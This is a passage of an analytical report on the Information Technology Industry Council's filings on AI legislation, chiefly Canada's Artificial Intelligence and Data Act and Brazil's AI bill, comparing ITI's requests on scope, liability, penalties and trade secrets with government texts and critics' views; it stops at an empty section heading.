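# Jason Oxman and ITI on AI laws in Canada, Brazil, the UK, Korea, Japan and India

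## ITI, Jason Oxman and the national laws they addressed

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of about 80 technology companies, based in Washington, D.C. Founded in 1916, it lobbies governments on trade, tax, privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Jason Oxman became its president and chief executive in 2019. Between 2022 and 2025, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and India each produced a law, a bill or a policy document on AI. Two of ITI's filings abroad describe in detail what such rules should contain. ITI (2022) is a submission to a commission of Brazil's Senate, and ITI (2023) is a brief to a committee of Canada's House of Commons.

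ITI is separate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with a similar name. Oxman sits on ITIF's board, according to a biography that Nasscom, the Indian technology trade association, published for its 2025 forum of chief executives.

### Members, money and leadership

Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, wrote in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that the 80 companies ITI represents include chipmakers, frontier AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). The members include Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, according to Reuters (*Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026), and Google, according to Curi (*Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, 2026). Members' dues supply most of ITI's income, according to Altiorem, an online library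 on sustainable finance.

The companies that fund ITI are largely the ones that would have to comply with the laws it comments on, but their duties would differ. A rule that shifts a duty from companies that build models to companies that use them helps some members and burdens others, and several of the largest members both build and use models.

ITI's board elected Oxman in January 2019, as American Banker's *Jason Oxman leaving ETA for tech council CEO role* reported. He succeeded Dean Garfield, who had run ITI for nine years, according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Names New Leader* (2019). Oxman came from the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, and before that he worked at the Consumer Technology Association. Nasscom's 2025 biography still lists him as president and chief executive, and says he sits on the board of the American National Standards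 Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States. ITI regularly asks governments to rely on such standards.

### How ITI arrives at a position

As a trade association, ITI can only take positions that enough of its members will accept. Experts from the member companies work with its staff. In 2023 it set up the AI Futures Initiative, a task force of policy and technical specialists from member companies, to produce recommendations on AI. ITI first publishes its positions in general papers for governments anywhere. Its Canadian brief lists three of these: the Global AI Policy Recommendations (2021), principles on the transparency of AI systems (2022), and a guide to foundation models and the chain of companies around them (2023).

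Staff then adapt the general position to a particular country. According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2024), ITI has policy teams for Europe, Asia and the Americas, which report to one policy chief. The Brazilian and Canadian filings reflect this method. Both give the same warning, one in Portuguese and the other in English, that a broad definition of AI would cover nearly all modern software, including automation. Both also caution against writing inflexible rules too early in a fast-changing field. To find ITI's view of conditions specific to Brazil or Canada, a reader has to set aside this shared text.

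ITI calls the outcome of its internal process a consensus, but members can still disagree with it, as an episode in September 2026 showed. ITI had written to the Armed Services committees of Congress, asking them to take three export-control bills out of the annual defence bill. One would make companies track their AI chips after export, another would give Congress time to review certain chip licences, and the third would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported all three and quit the association. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership", Curi reported. Six months earlier, ITI had sided with Anthropic in a letter expressing concern over the Pentagon's decision to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

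ITI can therefore reach consensus without unanimity. An ITI filing is good evidence of what the membership as a whole would endorse, but not of what a particular member, such as Google or OpenAI, wanted from the same law. A member may lobby for something different under its own name.

### Who wrote the filings, and when

Husani Durans de Jesus, then ITI's senior manager of policy for the Americas, emailed the Brazilian submission on 10 June 2022, copying three ITI colleagues but not Oxman. The email went to a commission of jurists that the Senate had asked to draft a law on AI. It had three attachments, including slides for a panel on regulatory techniques at the Senate's international seminar on AI. Brazil's present bill, PL 2338, did not reach the Senate until May 2023, so ITI's 2022 comments concern what a Brazilian law should look like and cannot be objections to that bill's articles.

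ITI's Canadian brief, dated 28 November 2023, lists no individual author and does not mention Oxman. It addresses Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). ITI goes through AIDA section by section. It also responds to amendments that the responsible minister had proposed on 3 October 2023 and that the committee was still considering, so some of its complaints concern the original draft and others the proposed amendments.

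Each filing records ITI's position only as of its date, and the definition of AI that ITI recommended changed slightly between them. In 2022 ITI recommended the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then referred to objectives set by humans. By the time of the Canadian brief, the OECD had revised its wording to cover "explicit or implicit objectives", and ITI recommended the new version, which was only weeks old.

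As chief executive, Oxman is responsible for what ITI files, but a demand that appears only in a filing is ITI's, and it would be a mistake to quote it as something he said. Some of the statements he made in his own name are about ITI rather than any law. When he appointed a new policy chief in 2024, for example, ANSI quoted him as saying that the man would "help craft and build consensus for policies across the globe".

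ITI has continued to state its policy since 2023. Its AI Accountability Framework sets out steps for companies that build or use AI in high-risk settings, including frontier models. The framework also introduces a concept ITI calls auditability, which means that an organisation keeps the documents from its risk assessments, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. ITI also signs joint declarations as the American member of TECH7, a coalition of technology associations from the G7 countries. Its partners include TECHNATION of Canada, JEITA of Japan and techUK of the United Kingdom. One TECH7 declaration addressed the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 (TECH7, 2025). In a second declaration that June, TECH7 urged the G7 governments to work together on AI oversight and data flows (TECH7, 2025).

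In the most recent of these texts, from June 2026, Flynn asked the US government on ITI's behalf to reduce trade barriers abroad, get rid of foreign certification requirements that duplicate international ones, and seek commitments from other countries that make it easier to deploy AI. In 2022 and 2023, ITI had written to foreign legislatures directly.

### The terms of the argument

A *risk-based approach* ties a law's duties to the harm that a particular use of AI could do. Lawmakers define AI, then sort its uses by potential harm and put the heavy duties, such as assessments and monitoring, on the riskiest uses. Under such a law, software that picks which job applicants get an interview would carry many duties, while software that sorts holiday photographs would carry almost none, even if both ran on the same underlying model.

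The phrase leaves open who does the sorting. In Brazil, ITI wanted organisations to adjust their compliance to the results of their own risk assessments, because it considered them best placed to judge. In Canada, it asked for the act itself to set out the criteria, so that companies would know in advance whether it applied to them. The two requests are compatible if the statute sets the threshold and each company decides how to meet the duties above it. But they give companies a lot of discretion, and much depends on how precise the threshold is.

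A *high-impact system* is one that the law's main duties apply to because its use could seriously affect people. Canada and Korea use this term. ITI prefers "high-risk" because other jurisdictions use that term and it wants a common vocabulary. ITI considers a system high-risk when a bad outcome could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people, especially by discriminating against them or affecting their health, safety, freedom or human rights. The original draft of AIDA left the definition to later regulations, which is ITI's first objection to the bill's scope.

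Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model, a software firm builds it into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital uses the tool. The laboratory's product is a *foundation model*, a model that people can adapt to many tasks, often called "general-purpose AI" in laws. A *developer* is the organisation that produces a model or system. It controls things like the training data and the testing. A *deployer* is the organisation that decides how and for what purpose the system runs. In this example, the laboratory is clearly a developer and the hospital is clearly a deployer.

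The software firm is hard to classify because it produces a system and also decides what the laboratory's model is for. ITI acknowledged in its Canadian brief that one organisation can be both developer and deployer, and it also used the term "integrators" in its later accountability framework, MeriTalk reported. ITI notes that people sometimes call a deployer a "provider", but in the European Union's AI Act the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

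*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. If the ranking tool puts a dying patient at the back of the queue, ordinary fault-based law requires the family to show that somebody was careless, perhaps in choosing the training data or in ignoring a warning. Under strict liability, they need to show only the harm and what caused it. The payment goes to the injured person, whereas a fine goes to the state. ITI's sharper objections in Canada were to AIDA's fines and criminal penalties.

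A *voluntary technical standard* is a document, usually written by engineers from many companies and countries, that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or a law requires them to. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) names the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) among the main bodies that issue such standards. ITI asked Canada to recognise voluntary standards in the text of AIDA. It especially recommended ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications and the roles of those involved, to help decide who is responsible for what. That guide was still being prepared in November 2023.

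ITI's usual argument for standards is *interoperability*. In regulation, this means that countries' rules are similar enough that a company complying with one country's rules already meets most of another's.

### Six jurisdictions

The six governments chose measures that differ widely in legal force. Korea's act is binding, while a company that ignores India's guidelines breaks the law only if it also violates an older statute, such as one on data protection.

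| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | Last confirmed step | ITI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Part 3 of Bill C-27 | Would have been binding | Lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session | Brief of 28 November 2023 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 (PL 2338) | Binding if enacted | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies | Submission of 10 June 2022, before the bill existed |
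| United Kingdom | White paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* | No new statutory duties; existing regulators apply its principles | Published in March 2023; the government kept to the approach in February 2024 | Took part in consultations, by its own account; TECH7 declarations with techUK |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree | Binding | In force since 22 January 2026 | General papers |
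| Japan | AI promotion law | A statute, without fines for companies | Passed in May 2025; fully in force since September 2025 | General papers; TECH7 declarations with JEITA |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary | Published in November 2025 | General papers |

Korea's is the only entry with a confirmed step in 2026, so Brazil's bill in particular may have moved further than the table indicates.

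The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the Korean law as combining industrial promotion with basic duties on safety, transparency and user protection. It advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that the government planned a period of guidance before any fines. In July 2026, the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* still found problems in putting the law into practice.

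Two other American technology associations filed comments on Korea's draft decree. The Computer & Communications Industry Association raised concerns about transparency duties, impact assessments and how the ministry would decide which systems were high-impact (CCIA, 2025). The Business Software Alliance urged the ministry to suspend obligations on businesses (BSA, 2025). ITI had made similar points in Canada, but the associations decide their positions separately and no ITI filing on the decree is known, so these comments may not reflect its view. ITI's general papers are also weak evidence of what it wanted from Korea, Japan or India.

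## Which AI systems and harms a law should cover

ITI argues for a narrow law because most ordinary uses of AI can do little damage. In the policy recommendations attached to its Brazilian submission, ITI contrasted software that handles baggage at airports with software for human resources. A baggage software failure sends a suitcase to the wrong city, whereas people lose jobs when hiring software fails, and a hidden bias can do this to thousands of them at once. A law that imposes the same duties on both makes the airport pay for assessments that protect almost nobody and leaves the regulator less time for the hiring software. ITI advised Brazil's Congress to regulate AI because of the risks it may pose in "certain and specific sensitive contexts", and not "because it is AI".

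Rules about uses should also last longer. ITI warned both legislatures that a technical description of AI would soon be out of date. Engineers may abandon neural networks within a few years of a law about them, but a rule about hiring decisions would still apply.

### ITI's test for high-risk

The test in ITI's Canadian brief is whether a bad outcome could have a "legal or similarly significant" effect on someone. The phrase resembles wording in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions. Refusing someone a visa has a legal effect, while refusing them a mortgage has a similarly significant effect on their life without changing their legal status.

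Read literally, the test is fairly broad because it depends on what could happen and sets no minimum probability. Little besides the word "significant" excludes minor uses. ITI also cautioned against classifying by sector. Health care, for example, includes both diagnosing tumours and scheduling cleaning staff.

### What AIDA said and what ITI wanted

On 28 November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for AIDA, provided the full wording of the amendments he had outlined in October. ISED (2023), a package from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, contains the wording and the reasons for it. ITI's brief has the same date and responds only to the outline, so it cannot be the reason for any match between the November wording and ITI's requests, although ITI may have raised the same points with officials earlier.

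*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the minister's amendments into the original bill, so readers can easily see what he did not change. None of the amendments became law, because the bill lapsed in January 2025.

| Provision | AIDA as introduced | ITI's request | Minister's text of 28 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes of the act | To set common rules for trade in AI and prohibit conduct that may cause serious harm | State that the act takes a risk-based approach | Unchanged |
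| AI system | Processes "data related to human activities" by machine learning "or another technique" | The OECD's November 2023 definition | "using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output" |
| Biased output | Output that "adversely differentiates" on grounds such as race or sex, "without justification" | Replace "adversely" with "materially and unlawfully" | Unchanged |
| Harm | "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to their property, or their economic loss | A new definition, limited to unintended effects of high-risk systems | Unchanged |
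| High-impact system | Any system that meets criteria in later regulations | Precise criteria in the act itself | A schedule of seven classes of use, which the cabinet could amend |
| General-purpose system | No separate duties | No automatic high-risk status, and duties only for what a developer can reasonably address | Separate duties before and after release |

### The definition of AI

In Brazil, ITI wanted the definition of AI to centre on software that learns. Most programs that make decisions follow rules that a programmer wrote, but modern AI systems learn from data how to decide. ITI considered this the source of the new questions about fairness and accountability. Without this distinction, the definition would cover a great deal of software that raises no such questions or that other laws already regulate.

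The OECD definition that ITI recommended in 2022 did not clearly achieve this. It covered any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, which arguably includes a program with fixed rules for approving loans. The November 2023 version is closer to what ITI wanted, because the system must infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The minister's definition also depends on inference. ITI objected that his October outline used the term "technological" system and seemed to conflate the model with the system, and it asked the committee to keep closer to the OECD definition. The minister's definition and the OECD's 2023 version would cover the same systems, with few exceptions, if any, so ITI's request was mostly about using the same wording in every country.

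A more important difference was that the original bill's definition referred to data about human activities. ITI had urged Brazil to distinguish "human-facing" systems from others, such as software that analyses weather-sensor data and passes the results to another system that studies climate patterns. Such software poses no privacy risk, so a privacy assessment would serve no purpose. AIDA as introduced might have excluded it, since weather readings are hardly data about human activities. The minister's definition and the OECD's both cover it, so it would avoid the heavier duties only if it was not classed as high-impact.

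The weather example also shows a weakness in ITI's distinction. An insurer could use the same analysis to set premiums, or a town could use it to decide when to evacuate. ITI partly allowed for this by adding that lawmakers should ask whether a system can affect a person's safety or fundamental rights. But that is already the high-risk test, so the label "human-facing" seems to add little.

### Explanations and human oversight

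ITI applied the same reasoning to two common safeguards, explanations and human oversight. It told Brazil that explaining how a system reached a decision is useful in some cases and pointless in others, and that lawmakers must weigh explanations against trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers. For uses with no significant effect on individuals, companies might not need to explain anything. ITI also described a low-risk system that measures water consumption, where a human supervisor would add little besides cost. It noted that people can make results worse, for instance by interfering in mathematical calculations.

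These are good arguments against a universal rule, but even a water meter can cause harm. A faulty reading can produce a bill that a poor household cannot pay, and somebody should then be able to check it, even if nobody needs to watch the meter. One of ITI's arguments about explanations is much weaker. In the attached recommendations, ITI claimed that no explanation is necessary if an odd result is really an error, because the algorithm will learn to discard it in later versions. That may improve the system for later users, but it doesn't help the applicant whom the earlier version rejected.

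### Biased output

Under AIDA, companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "harm or biased output", so the definitions of harm and biased output would have determined what they had to look for. ITI wanted to change the definition of biased output because, it said, some bias is useful. It cited a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication and gave the example of shopping sites that model customers' preferences.

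AIDA posed little threat to those sites, because its definition covered only adverse treatment on grounds prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act and exempted output that reduces a group's disadvantage. ITI's wording would instead have raised the threshold for calling output biased. "Materially" would have excluded small differences in treatment, and "unlawfully" would have excluded any output that didn't already break a law. ITI wanted to match existing human rights law, and companies would benefit from a single standard of discrimination. But AIDA's duties were preventive, and before release a developer can measure whether a hiring tool favours men but is much less able to predict whether a tribunal would find the difference unlawful.

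In its Brazilian comments on bias, which are more practical, ITI accepted that biased systems can "amplify negative impacts on individuals, organizations, and society". It asked Brazil's Congress not to prescribe particular techniques, because experts had not agreed on how to measure or correct bias. It also asked for a legal way to process sensitive personal data to measure and correct bias, as the EU's draft AI Act proposed. A bank with no record of its applicants' race will struggle to find out whether its software rejects Black applicants more often, and Brazil's data-protection law restricts the use of such records.

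### Psychological harm and "unintended" effects

ITI asked what legal standard or process would be used to prove psychological harm. The question was reasonable, because AIDA's definition did not distinguish diagnosed depression from brief distress. The Canadian Bankers Association's *CBA Recommendations on Bill C‑27 Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* also called for clearer thresholds for physical, psychological and economic harm.

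ITI then proposed its own definition of harm, "an unintended effect from the use of a high-risk AI system" with a significant impact on an individual's health, safety, freedom or human rights. This wording has several problems.

The word "unintended" seems to leave out deliberate harm. If a company built a system to pressure gamblers into betting more, their distress would be intended and so, read literally, would not count as harm. ITI probably had accidents in mind and expected the criminal provisions to deal with malice. Even then, it is unclear whose intention counts when a fraudster misuses a voice-cloning tool to cause harm that its developer did not intend.

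ITI's definition also makes harm depend on the system's classification. An injury from a system outside the high-risk category would not count as harm under the act, however serious, so nobody could cite it as harm to show that the system belonged in the category. ITI also asked for the definition of a high-impact system to clarify which harms lawmakers wanted to prevent, but if the two definitions refer to each other, they can't settle hard cases.

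ITI's list omits property damage and economic loss, which AIDA included. Someone who loses savings to a faulty financial AI system would have to argue that the loss affected their health, safety, freedom or rights. ITI gave no reason for the omission, which may be an oversight.

### The minister's seven classes

ITI's objection to leaving the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations had wide support. Bahr-Gedalia (2024), writing for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, also wanted the bill to define the term so that businesses would have certainty. ISED said the most consistent feedback it had received on AIDA was a request for more clarity.

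The minister's answer was a schedule. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within one of these classes:

1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, which services, at what cost and in what order of priority
3. biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
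4. moderating content on online platforms, or prioritising how they present it
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other law covers
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
7. assistance to police and other peace officers

ITI welcomed the attempt at a list but wanted the committee to narrow each class to uses with a potentially significant negative impact. It called the term "services" extremely broad. The November text, which ITI had not seen, has this problem. If a cinema used AI software to offer some customers cheaper tickets, the software would be high-impact because it would determine the cost of a service to an individual.

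ISED had a serious reason for the class, because companies have long refused services to people based on where they live, a practice known as redlining. AI can repeat this unnoticed. ISED also expected that a low-risk use within a class would need only "minimal mitigation effort". But the cinema's supplier would still have had to assess adverse impacts, test its safeguards, write a manual and keep records. The Canadian Bankers Association wanted risk thresholds within each class, which is similar to ITI's filter. Such a threshold would exclude the cinema but still cover a lender that priced loans by postcode.

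ITI was most concerned about the class covering content ranking and moderation systems. It argued that these systems were not comparable to those that decide on jobs or health care, that data-protection law already covered how content is prioritised, and that the class could discourage the use of automated tools that keep platforms safe. Several of ITI's largest members run such platforms. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told IT World Canada that the inclusion of these systems "comes as a surprise". Bernard Généreux, a member of the committee, asked witnesses whether the class went too far, given that Canada had already passed a law on online streaming, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

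### A worked example: ranking social media posts

Suppose a social network uses AI to show each user first the posts they are most likely to react to. Under the minister's schedule, the system is high-impact simply because its intended use is to prioritise content on a social media service, regardless of whether the network serves teenagers or amateur gardeners.

The company must then assess the system's likely adverse impacts before launch, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether those measures work. Once the system is running, people must oversee it, users must be able to give feedback, and the company must publish a plain-language description. If the company has reason to suspect serious harm, it must investigate. If it confirms the harm, it must stop the system until it has better safeguards and report to the AI and Data Commissioner, the official the bill would have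 put in charge of enforcement.

ITI's test requires considering what could go wrong. On the gardening network, a bad ranking makes someone miss a post about roses, so the system is not high-risk. On the teenagers' network, the system could show a distressed girl more posts about self-harm because she lingers on them, which is a significant effect on health. It might also discriminate by ranking posts in a minority dialect lower. ISED gave both kinds of risk as reasons for the class.

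ITI's test would cover at least some of the systems that ITI wanted off the list. The test spares the gardeners a lot of pointless work and supports narrowing the class, but it doesn't support ITI's broader claim that ranking systems as a group differ from the others. Its main practical drawback is that the company would make the first judgement about its own product and would have a commercial reason to find that the effects are small.

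### General-purpose AI

ITI argued that a foundation model should not count as high-risk merely because someone could put it to a high-risk use. The same model may draft birthday messages and summarise medical records, and its developer cannot foresee every use. ITI did accept some duties for developers, which could include using relevant, high-quality training data as far as possible, managing known risks, disclosing information about the data and the model's design, and giving technical documents to the companies that build on the model.

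The minister's text kept general-purpose systems separate from high-impact ones, although a system could be both. It also limited the developer's assessment to "reasonably foreseeable" uses, which meets part of ITI's complaint. But the duties were heavier than those for high-impact systems in one respect, because a qualified third party had to check the developer's compliance before release. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make their best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated.

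ISED justified this by the scale at which general-purpose systems operate. Its example was undetectable synthetic content, which can spread disinformation and damage democratic institutions. ITI replied that risk depends on the context of use. That argument is strong for uses like medical advice, where the hospital knows more than the AI laboratory. It is weaker for disinformation, because the model itself provides the ability to produce convincing fakes in bulk, and the people who misuse it will not carry out risk assessments.

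### The critics' case

Canadian civil society groups criticised AIDA from the opposite direction. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, called it "a fundamentally broken piece of legislation" that put human rights at risk for "narrow industry interests". Three organisations, including the digital rights group OpenMedia, and six individuals, most of them academics, signed the paper. They wanted Parliament to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and start again, and offered amendments only in case the committee went ahead with it.

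Their main objection to AIDA's scope was that it recognised harm only to individuals. Suppose software shows an advertisement for well-paid jobs to 10% of the men on a website and 8% of the women. Each woman's chance of seeing it is two percentage points lower than a man's, and she will never know. Among a million women, 20,000 fewer see it than would at the men's rate. Erica Ifill, the founder of Not In My Colour, argued that this focus on individuals weakens enforcement when AI affects a whole marginalised group, according to *Op-ed*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

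AIDA's definition of biased output might have covered the advertisement, since sex is a prohibited ground. If the definition had included ITI's word "materially", a company could have argued that two points were too few to matter to any one woman. Neither version would have covered harm to an election. The minister's amendments did not close this gap. ISED defended the class for content ranking by citing that ranking's effects on society, but the duty to reduce risks still covered only harm to individuals and biased output.

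Balsillie and colleagues proposed extending the definition of "harm" to cover identifiable groups, collectively owned property and human rights, and including risks to democracy and the environment in the act's purposes. They wanted impact assessments for all AI systems, with deeper ones for riskier systems. They also objected to defining "high-impact" by intended use alone. Under that definition, a chatbot built for office work would fall outside the health class even if thousands of lonely people used it as a therapist. According to openparliament.ca, Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher and one of the signatories, told the committee that the EU listed specific unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, while the minister's classes lacked such detail.

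Critics who said AIDA served industry mostly objected to how the government wrote it. In December 2023 a group of organisations and individuals sent the committee a *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023), which blamed the bill's flaws on a process biased towards industry. Balsillie and colleagues added that the government had not meaningfully consulted First Nations. Champagne (2023) had sent the committee a list of meetings to show how many groups officials had met. But the critics' complaint was about the period before he introduced the bill, and the first meeting on the list took place a week after he introduced it, on 23 June 2022.

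ITI's objections show that AIDA was not simply what large technology companies wanted. ITI partly agreed with the critics on process, urging the committee to consult everyone concerned, including people whom AI affects, before changing the draft. Its best reply on scope is that a duty to assess every system would spread attention thinly and cost small companies most. It could also point out that its high-risk test mentions discrimination and human rights. ITI does not answer the critics on collective harm in its Canadian brief. In Brazil the year before, it had acknowledged harm to society, yet the definition it proposed to Canada covers only significant effects on "an individual's health, safety, freedom or human rights".

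## Who should answer for harm, and with what penalties

ITI argues that responsibility for an AI system's risks should depend on who can control them. Developers know the model best, so they should manage the risks that come from it, while deployers, who often deal directly with the people a system affects, should manage the risks of its particular use. ITI asked Canada to write this division into AIDA. In Brazil, it argued that liability for compensation should likewise depend on each party's role and its ability to control the use and reduce the risks.

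### A hiring tool under AIDA

AIDA as introduced mostly lacked this division. Under section 5(2), a person was "responsible" for a system if they designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation, according to *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), the copy of the bill in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. ITI asked which organisation would have to meet the requirements, or whether both would, when one develops a system and sells it to another that manages it.

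Suppose a software company trains a hiring tool on ten years of recruitment records and sells it to a supermarket chain with shops in several provinces. The tool scores each applicant out of 100, and the chain interviews only those who score above 70. The employers in the records rarely hired people with gaps in their careers, so the tool gives low scores to women who took time off to raise children.

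On a plain reading of section 5(2), the answer to ITI's question is that both companies are responsible. Both would have had to assess whether the tool was high-impact, take measures against harm and biased output, monitor those measures, and notify the minister of material harm. That would be difficult because the chain has never seen the training records and the software company doesn't know about the cut-off of 70. Each might assume that the other had tested for bias, or both might pay for the same tests. The bill clearly separated the two roles only in the duty to publish a description, where the seller had to explain the intended use and the operator the actual use.

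ITI wanted to fix this by writing its definitions of developer and deployer into the act. The software company, as developer, would test the tool and document its limits, and the chain, as deployer, would check how its cut-off affects female applicants.

This division is sensible, but it depends on the developer sharing what it knows. ITI acknowledged that deployers can best assess a particular use "when equipped with necessary information from developers". Yet it also wanted developers of foundation models to be able to withhold sensitive intellectual property from the companies that build on them. If the software company treats its training records as a trade secret, the chain cannot find out why the tool marks women down. Brazil's senators faced the same problem. The text that a Senate committee approved in December 2024 let a company request the information it needed for an impact assessment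 from others in the AI supply chain, but trade secrets still limited the request, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024).

Control can also move from one company to the other. If the supermarket chain retrains the tool on its own staff records, the software company's tests no longer show how the tool behaves. The Canadian minister's amendments addressed this case. ISED explained that if changes to a system were large enough to affect compliance, whoever controlled those changes would be responsible. This is consistent with ITI's principle.

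### The redrafted sections 8 and 9

Sections 8 and 9 of AIDA set out the duties to reduce risks and monitor the results. The minister's October 2023 outline proposed replacing these with separate duties for those who develop high-impact systems, those who make them available and those who manage their operation. ITI welcomed the change and asked the committee to define the three roles more fully.

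ITI also asked to change one word in the minister's outline. The outline required a company placing a system on the market to ensure beforehand that the necessary measures "with regard to the development" had been taken. ITI wanted to replace "development" with "deployment" to distinguish the roles clearly. But the minister's wording created a check on the developer, since a firm that resold the hiring tool would have had to ask whether anyone had tested it for bias. With ITI's wording, the reseller could have considered only deployment, without checking the developer's work.

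The full amendments of November 2023 seem to have dropped the single "person responsible". In the merged text by Austin and colleagues, the original subsection 5(2) is followed by a different one on systems that are both general-purpose and high-impact. The government had already announced in October, before ITI filed its brief, that it would divide the duties.

### Fines and the safe harbour

AIDA had two levels of offence. The lower level covered breaches of the duties in sections 6 to 12, such as assessing risks and keeping records, as well as obstructing or misleading the minister. The higher level covered more serious conduct and carried a maximum fine for companies of C$25 million or 5% of gross global revenue, according to the law firm Blakes (2022). The table gives the maximum penalties after conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious prosecutions.

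| Offence | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister | C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion |
| Using unlawfully obtained personal information for AI, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm, or releasing one to defraud the public | C$25 million or 5% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |

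ITI called the fines excessive and said they could drive development out of Canada, especially while the bill's definitions and division of responsibilities were unclear. It did not propose another figure. In its comments on the privacy half of Bill C-27, it objected to linking penalties to global revenue at all and wanted them tied more closely to the harm done to individuals.

The complaint about proportion is strongest for small companies. C$10 million is more than 3% of revenue for any company earning less than about C$333 million a year. A start-up with revenue of C$2 million would have faced a maximum fine of five times its annual revenue, while the maximum for ITI's largest members would have been 3% of revenue. A court could have imposed much less, but a small company's lawyers would have had to warn it about the maximum.

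Fines based on harm can be hard to calculate and too small for a big company to notice. If a hiring tool slightly reduces each of 20,000 women's chances of getting a job, the harm to each is hard to value in money, and the total may be small compared with the company's profits. A fine set as a percentage of revenue is at least large enough for a big company to notice. Brazil's 2023 bill compromised by capping fines at 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infraction.

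ITI also requested a safe harbour for organisations that had done due diligence. AIDA already had a similar defence for lower-level offences, which ITI's brief does not mention. Section 30(4) in AGORA's copy protects anyone who establishes that they "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". A safe harbour could still have helped, because a defence applies only after a prosecution has begun, and the accused has to prove it. AIDA also provided for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, and left their amounts and any defences to later regulations. ITI had good reason to want protection there, but it did not explain what would count as due diligence. For the hiring tool, one bias test before the sale might be enough, or the company might have to repeat it every year.

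ITI took its justification for the safe harbour largely from its Brazilian submission. Both filings state that AI supply chains are complex and that some participants may not know of one another or of how others use their products. ITI applied this argument to compensation in Brazil and to fines under AIDA in Canada. It is less persuasive in Canada, because a company can keep its own records and test its own product without knowing everyone else in the chain.

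AIDA gave injured people no new right to sue. A woman the hiring tool rejected would have had to rely on the government to enforce AIDA, or on older law such as human rights legislation. The privacy half of the bill contained a right to sue, and ITI asked the committee to revisit it because it might encourage litigation.

### Criminal offences

ITI argued that "criminalizing artificial intelligence" before the industry had agreed on standards would discourage companies from developing and adopting it in Canada. ITI wanted criminal liability only for the intentional use of an AI system to cause serious physical harm or serious fraud.

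AIDA made it an offence to break fairly ordinary duties, including record-keeping. ITI's objection is reasonable, because a regulator can deal with missing paperwork through an administrative penalty, and the threat of prosecution might make engineers reluctant to write down problems.

The request would also have narrowed the most serious offences. Under AIDA, a company could have committed a crime by releasing a system that it knew was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or by being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm. Suppose engineers warn their managers that a companion chatbot is likely to drive some depressed users to severe breakdowns, and the managers, who don't intend any harm, release it anyway to meet a deadline. They could have been guilty under AIDA but not under ITI's proposal, which leaves out recklessness and psychological harm.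 ITI's wording also refers to the *use* of a system, so it might apply to a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool but not to a company that knowingly supplies it to him.

### Source code and trade secrets

AIDA would have let the minister order a company to hand over records, undergo an audit at its own expense, and publish information about its compliance. ITI asked for language ruling out compulsory disclosure of source code, intellectual property, or any information that could endanger cybersecurity.

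The bill already ruled out much of what ITI feared. In AGORA's copy, section 18 barred the minister from making a company publish confidential business information, and section 23 required the minister to protect any the government obtained. The basic records described a company's measures only "in general terms". The minister could demand the more detailed records only with reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output.

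ITI's wording would also have kept this material from the regulator. Secrets become less safe when more people hold copies, and the bill let the minister share them, on conditions, with other regulators such as the Privacy Commissioner. But an investigator who suspects that the hiring tool penalises career gaps may need to see the code or the training data to prove it. An exception for all "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything a software company produces. A narrower rule could have let an independent auditor examine the code on the company's premises without taking a copy, which would have addressed much of the security concern.

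### The Brazilian case against strict liability

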